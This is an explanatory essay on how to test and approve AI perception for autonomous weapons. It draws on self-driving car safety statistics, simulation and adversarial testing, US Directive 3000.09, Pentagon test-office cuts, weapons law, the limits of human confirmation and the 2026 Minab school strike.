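Self-driving cars are the best-known example of how long it takes to demonstrate a very low error rate. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, examined how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. At the time, human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

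By the rule for clean tests, showing a rate no higher than that takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars caused some deaths, but 20% fewer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

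Ten years later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly RAND's smaller figure. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence, because the difference is large and the crash reports are public. Waymo still considers the distance too short to compare deaths separately.

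The results for single cities show how the same arithmetic works on a smaller scale. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of them:

| City | Miles driven | Upper limit on the rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The cars have clean records in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but only the Los Angeles record is long enough to show that they are safer than human drivers by this measure.

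Waymo's total also pools many software versions, so it measures the programme's record better than the current version's. The conditions are limited too, since none of these cities gets much snow.

A good average can hide a recurring error in one situation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator is investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the incidents happened after the company said it had finished installing a software fix. In one case in Austin, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. The cars encounter stopped school buses on so few of their miles that even frequent errors there would barely change the overall crash rate.

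Evidence like the robotaxi record is also hard to collect for a weapon. Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers, in cities where people report crashes and police records provide a human crash rate for comparison. After a strike, there may be nobody to establish whether the person killed was a combatant, and there is no comparable human error rate per decision.

### Simulation and chosen scenarios

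Testers can find faults much faster if they create difficult situations instead of waiting for them. If a fault affects one encounter in 10,000, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 random encounters. If a stress test with smoke and half-hidden people raises the fault's rate to one in 100, they will almost certainly see it in 1,000 trials. But the share of failures in a stress test or corruption benchmark is not the error rate in use, because its designers chose how often the difficult conditions occurred. A stress test also doesn't help find a fault if the testers never think of the condition that triggers it.

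Scenario coverage makes testing more systematic. Testers divide the operating conditions into types of scenario, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, and test each one. Zhao and colleagues point out that testing every type still doesn't give an error rate, because the rate depends on how often each type occurs and how often the system fails in it.

Finding more faults does not always make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. They also show that spreading tests evenly over all scenario types is better at finding the faults that matter when those faults lie in a rare type, while ordinary driving is better when they lie in a common one.

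Importance sampling corrects for having tested rare conditions too often. Testers weight each result by how often its conditions occur in use, divided by how often they occurred in the test. If smoke is present in 1% of real encounters but half of 10,000 simulated ones, each failure in smoke counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. With 100 failures in smoke and none in clear air, the estimated error rate is

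100 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.02%, or one in 5,000

This method is efficient, but its estimate depends on the assumption that smoke is present in 1% of encounters. If the true share is 20%, the overall error rate is 0.4%. The clear-air result is also uncertain, because 5,000 trials without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as 0.06%, three times the overall estimate of 0.02%.

A simulator can run millions of encounters, which reduces chance variation but does not correct errors in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between simulated and real estimates into chance variation in each and a fixed bias in the simulator. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Doubling the number of simulated runs is not enough to show that the two rates agree to within two percentage points, so the engineers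 have to improve the simulator.

The improved simulator then gives a rate of 2.7% to 3.0% from 50,000 runs. That range applies only to the simulated world, and the real rate could still differ by up to two percentage points. Comparing the simulator with real trials does not work for rare errors, because a system that fails once in 10,000 encounters has a 95% chance of passing all 500 real trials. A simulator that wrongly predicts no failures would then appear to match reality.

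Evidence from simulation can still reduce the number of real trials needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines a limited prior belief with test results and assumes the worst about everything else. If engineers have grounds to be 90% confident that the error rate is at most one in 100,000, this method requires about 8,300 error-free real trials for 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. If the evidence justifies only 50% initial confidence, they need about 33,000 trials, which is more than the simple calculation requires with no prior belief. The saving therefore depends on how well simulations or design checks justify the 90%.

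### An opponent who chooses after the test

All these methods require an estimate of how often each scenario will occur. Zhao and colleagues already list this as an unsolved problem for cars, because new roads and roadworks change these frequencies. In war, an opponent can change them on purpose after the test, in response to what the machine does.

Suppose a detector passes 30,000 independent trials with people in all kinds of clothing and postures. The result supports an error rate below one in 10,000 for people like those in the test. But the detector could still miss everyone who crawls under a grey blanket, if almost nobody in the test did so. If soldiers discover this and all use grey blankets, the detector will miss every one of them. The test soundly measured the average error rate across the behaviour it sampled, but the soldiers no longer behave that way.

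The arithmetic of clean tests also helps an opponent. If one disguise in 10,000 defeats the detector, an opponent who tries 30,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding one that works. Software could run that many digital trials quickly on a captured machine or a similar detector. A calculated search, like the one that produced the altered traffic cones, needs far fewer trials.

A successful tactic also spreads. If a hundred machines run the same network, they all share the weakness it exploits, so their errors are not independent. An army that planned for one failure in 10,000 could have all its machines fail on the same day.

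Testing is still useful against an opponent. In red-team testing, an army or developer pays people to try to defeat the system before a real opponent does. One success proves that a weakness exists. If every attempt fails, the test supports a narrower claim, for instance that 20 teams with a month each and full access to the detector all failed. If future opponents were like those teams, the 95% upper confidence limit on their chance of success would be 14%. That limit does not apply to opponents with more time, better equipment or a new idea, and 20 teams with the same training may provide far less evidence than 20 independent trials.

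Restricting where and when the machine operates can support a stronger claim. Patel and Jung use the fact that an average can never exceed its largest component:

overall error rate = sum of (share of each condition × error rate in that condition) ≤ highest error rate in any condition

If a system's error rate meets the limit separately in clear air, rain, smoke and darkness, its overall error rate meets the limit however often each condition occurs. An opponent who can only change how often there is smoke therefore cannot push the error rate above the limit. However, each condition needs its own test. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000 in all of ten conditions, each condition needs about 53,000 trials without an error, or 530,000 in total. Even then, the limit may be exceeded if the opponent can create an untested condition or pick the hardest cases within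 a tested one.

Restricting the detector to areas where valid targets are common also makes more of its alarms correct. In a closed area where half the objects are valid targets, 99% of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example would be correct, compared with 9% where only one object in 1,000 is a valid target. The 99% would no longer apply if families fleeing the fighting entered the area or the opponent filled it with decoys, and the detector's output might not show the change.

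## Testing and approval before lethal use

An error rate applies only to stated targets and conditions, so the approval process for a weapon should begin by stating them. Suppose a developer proposes a ground robot with a camera and a lidar that may fire at tanks without human approval inside a closed area of 4 square kilometres. The requirement might be that in daylight, at a visibility above 500 m, the robot finds 80% of tanks within 300 m and fires at fewer than one in 10,000 of the other objects it encounters. The requirement also has to define which tanks count as targets, since a burnt-out wreck and a tank whose crew is surrendering both have the shape of a tank.

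### Evidence at each stage

| Stage | Evidence about perception | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | range and alignment of the sensors, and miss and false alarm rates on recorded data | how errors combine in a moving machine |
| Simulation | behaviour in many staged situations, including dangerous ones | how far the simulator differs from reality |
| Live trials | detections of real vehicles, decoys and mannequins in real weather | how people behave when they are not following a script |
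| Operational testing | results with ordinary soldiers as operators and a team playing the opponent | tactics the team did not try |
| Legal review and approval | no new measurements, only a judgement of the existing ones | anything the tests left out |
| Training | how often operators notice wrong detections | how they perform under fire |
| Monitoring in use | logs of detections, cancelled attacks and known errors | errors that nobody discovers |
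| Retesting | a comparison of the new model or sensor with the old one | errors on cases outside the test set |

Nearly all public measurements of camera-lidar fusion belong in the first two rows. Developers often leave operational testing until late in development, when a faulty design is expensive to change. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, has recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test repeatedly using digital copies of a weapon, and regularly ask users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the agency's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

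Retesting is the hardest stage to do properly. Engineers can run a new model on stored recordings, but this reveals only the errors it makes on those recordings. If they replace the lidar, the old recordings do not contain the points that the new sensor would have measured. A developer who needed 30,000 error-free trials for each monthly version would have to run 1,000 trials a day.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

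The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The version that took effect in January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The robot in the example would therefore be autonomous even if an officer had ordered it to attack every tank in the area. A drone whose pilot locks on to a vehicle before the software takes over would usually be semi-autonomous.

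The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the directive's conditions are common sense for any weapon, since every weapon must be usable within the law.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both pass realistic tests. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. In annotations published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre notes that the new version replaced the 2012 version's "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement.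 The new wording is also more realistic, because no test can ensure that a detector will work, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The directive's definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, spoofing, decoys and unexpected situations, so a robot that fires at an inflatable tank may have failed even if its software ran as designed. The directive's stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so unpublished numerical limits may exist for particular weapons. The same official oversees concrete, testable requirements for every part of the weapon that is not AI. For the AI, the directive calls for testable versions of the department's ethical principles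 and for tests against the weapon's design requirements.

A panel of three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels, with the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. At the first review, they check that the developer plans to test the weapon to a standard that matches the possible consequences of an unintended attack. At the second, they check the test results, the legal review, the training and the monitoring plan, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Quick reprogramming is useful against a new decoy, but every change weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

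Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review, although they still need testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or mass attacks, and select only objects as targets
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

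None of the exemptions lets an autonomous weapon select people as targets and use lethal force against them without senior review, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Retraining a detector on new footage might or might not count as a substantial difference, which matters because a retrained detector can lose accuracy on objects it used to recognise.

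Little public evidence shows how the review works in practice. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether weak evidence about a weapon's detector has ever led the review to stop that weapon.

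### Changes ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, although the Pentagon may have a newer, unreleased one.

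The memorandum calls for both faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing, and these aims can conflict. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those the system was not intended for. A detector could be reliable in clear daylight but not at all robust in smoke, so a test report should give evidence for each property. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

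Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid update could endanger US troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its existing definitions rather than replace them.

Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence act that would make the review process law. The draft would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Such a repository could be valuable for studying detectors, since mistaking a farmer's van for a target is the same error whether or not the attack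 is cancelled. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, reports that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the previous year's act already requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses.

### The Pentagon's test office

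Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check the military's testing independently. The armed services run most tests, while the office approves test plans for major weapons and assesses the results. For the robot in the example, the office's staff might ask whether the trials included decoys and smoke, and whether the developer had counted thousands of video frames as independent trials.

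In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts at the office. He said they would save $300 million a year, and that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

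| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has recovered about a quarter of the posts it lost, but few of those are in land warfare, the area most relevant to a ground robot. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts, but the auditors' figures show a loss of 59.

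The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Several factors contributed, so the staff cuts do not explain all of the fall. The auditors found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, had predicted that a staff of about 30 would not have the resources for all the office's tasks.

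By May 2026, the office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected its testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks for buying weapons are outside the office's formal mandate, so any AI weapons fielded by that route would be too. The Senate draft would give the office a central role in testing autonomous weapons, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

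This makes it less likely that someone outside the programme would notice if the Pentagon fielded a weapon with a bad detector, but it does not show that the Pentagon has done so.

### Legal review in the United States and Britain

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state that has joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a completed one before fielding.

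One of the reviewers' main questions is whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target. For the robot, the answer depends on its measured errors and where the army will use it. If it mistakes 1% of tractors for tanks, its use may be lawful in an empty desert but not in farmland at harvest time. A lawyer given only a mean average precision score cannot make this distinction. A review also cannot settle whether each later attack will be lawful, because commanders must still take feasible precautions to spare civilians at the time.

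Britain has joined the protocol and publishes more about its procedure than most states. The defence ministry's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes how military lawyers review a weapon at several points during its purchase, but the ministry does not publish the reviews. Separate rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), cover AI from planning to disposal and require defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for it. British policy also rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase about appropriate levels of judgement, that wording leaves open whether a person must confirm each target.

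### Numerical limits and the UN talks

Neither Article 36 nor any of these American or British documents sets a numerical limit on how often an autonomous weapon may attack the wrong person or object. The Senate draft would require only that weapons be robust enough to minimise failures.

International law limits the failure rates of some landmines. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter outside marked areas. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. A limit on recognition errors would be much harder to write. A mine's timer fails at roughly the same rate whoever is nearby, while a detector's error rate depends on who is present, what they wear and whether they are trying to deceive it.

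A group of government experts has met under the same convention since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons. It works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Its current mandate is to draft elements of a possible agreement, which may or may not be legally binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC have called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

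The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that a growing number of states and campaign groups wanted regulation or a ban. In a UN committee vote in November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, and five opposed it, including the United States and Russia. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and even if the review conference agreed to start negotiating one, states would still have to draft and ratify it. The general law of armed conflict applies to these weapons in the meantime.

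### What road-vehicle standards could contribute

Car makers have more practical methods for handling perception errors. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken but a sensor or algorithm is not good enough. The black car that returned almost no lidar points in the rain is a typical example. Engineers list the conditions that could trigger such an error, reduce the risk from those they know, and search for others. They also set and justify a limit on the remaining risk, because the standard does not give a number.

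UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case, which is a written argument that links a claim about safety to evidence. It does not set a pass mark either, but it requires the developer to state assumptions that others can challenge. The British military already uses safety cases for its equipment.

For the robot, the main claim might be that it fires at fewer than one non-target in 10,000 inside the closed area. The supporting evidence would include separate trials in clear air, rain and smoke, tests with decoys, and proof that the robot stops when its lidar fails. One assumption would be that no civilians are in the area. If civilians enter, the argument no longer justifies letting the robot fire.

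UL 4600 also requires developers to measure, during use, whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. An army could do the same by tracking how often the two sensors disagree, how often operators reject a target, and how many people patrols find in supposedly empty areas. A rise in any of these would be a reason to suspend use before anyone died. The directive already requires monitoring and many of the checks in UL 4600, but it does not require one argument that connects them.

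Some safety methods that work for road vehicles would not transfer to weapons. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to other standards, and a list of triggering conditions is less complete when an opponent is inventing new ones. A weapon's fallback is safer for bystanders than a car's, because holding fire does not directly harm them, whereas stopping suddenly can cause a crash. But holding fire may leave the army's own soldiers exposed, so commanders may be tempted to lower the threshold for firing.

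### What a person can check

Requiring a person to confirm each target is the most commonly proposed safeguard. How much it helps depends on whether that person has better information than the machine and enough time to use it.

A rule of thumb from 1958 gives a rough idea of what an operator can recognise in an image. The US Army researcher John Johnson found that, for a 50% chance of success, observers needed the equivalent of about 2 pixels across the narrowest part of an object to notice that something was there, 8 to recognise its general class, and 13 to identify its exact type. In the nuScenes front camera, a person half a metre wide would span that many pixels at about 285, 70 and 45 m respectively. A longer lens would extend these distances, while fog or a poor video link would shorten them.

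A drone flying at 20 m/s covers the last 70 m in 3.5 seconds. An operator using that camera would not have an even chance of recognising a human shape until those last few seconds, and would then still have to work out whether the person was surrendering.

An operator who sees the same degraded image as the detector is likely to make some of the same errors. In the earlier example, the detector raises 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are correct. If the operator approves all the valid targets and rejects 90% of the false alarms, about half of the approved attacks are on the wrong object. If poor images lead the operator to reject only half of the false alarms, 84% of the approved attacks are on the wrong object. Spending 20 seconds on each alarm would take about six hours in total.

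Operators can do better when they have information that the detector lacks. They may know from a radio message that villagers are leaving along a certain road, or may be able to send a second drone to look from another side. Testers can measure the benefit by mixing known false alarms into an exercise without telling the operators and counting how many they approve. Without such a test, the operator's presence is weak evidence that the system is safe.

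People also make serious errors without AI. In the older Maven figures, human analysts got 16% of objects wrong. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew believed the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had recorded it climbing. In 2003, by contrast, a US Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado as a missile, and the crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

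*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a similar error from the ground. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos's snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts seemed to confirm it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. The sources all supported the same wrong conclusion, as a camera and a lidar can.

Ramos thinks software that points out contradictions might have helped, but opposes letting a machine decide in close ground combat, because a soldier there has to judge intent, such as whether a child at the roadside is playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as the open ocean. The account supports using software as a second check, but it describes only one human error, so it cannot show whether people or machines make fewer wrong decisions.

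The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the area, duration and scale of use, and human supervision with time to intervene. The limits on use do not depend on an operator spotting every error in an image. Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty, transparent US reviews and few waivers. *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, focuses on accountability when people cannot understand the AI systems used in targeting.

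Industry is divided. Several Ukrainian drone makers leave the final decision to a person. In January, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, and Liang reports that the Pentagon then took coercive action against the company. The Pentagon believes the law and the chain of command should set the limits, not a supplier. Neither position establishes whether a particular detector is accurate enough.

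### The Minab school strike

A strike in Iran shows why accurate detection is not enough. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. It also reports that Maven, built by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams may have worked at the same time.

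If outdated intelligence was the main cause, a better camera or lidar on the weapon might not have helped. A building can keep the same shape after its use changes, so a lidar could measure its walls to the centimetre and a detector could match it perfectly to a stored target, even if the record listing it as military was years out of date. A recent image showing children or a playground might have revealed the change, but someone would have had to collect it, compare it with the record and act on it.

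The phrase "over-reliance on AI" is too vague to identify the error. Software might have labelled an image wrongly, passed on an old record accurately, or ranked targets so quickly that people stopped checking them. Better detection would help only with the first. Such an error also may not count as an unintended engagement under Directive 3000.09, because the definition depends on what commanders and operators intended to attack. A missile that hits the building a commander selected may have worked as designed, even if the commander was wrong about who was inside.

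*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an interest in saying so, but the statement is consistent with the reports that the intelligence was old. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he does not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. If someone did approve the target, their approval did not prevent the deaths.

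Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Democratic lawmakers have also written to defence officials about possible errors in AI-assisted operations (Law360, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

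The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab by 26 November. To tell a perception error from a targeting error, investigators would need the date of the last image of the school, the software's output, the warnings and who received them, and how long each person spent on the decision.
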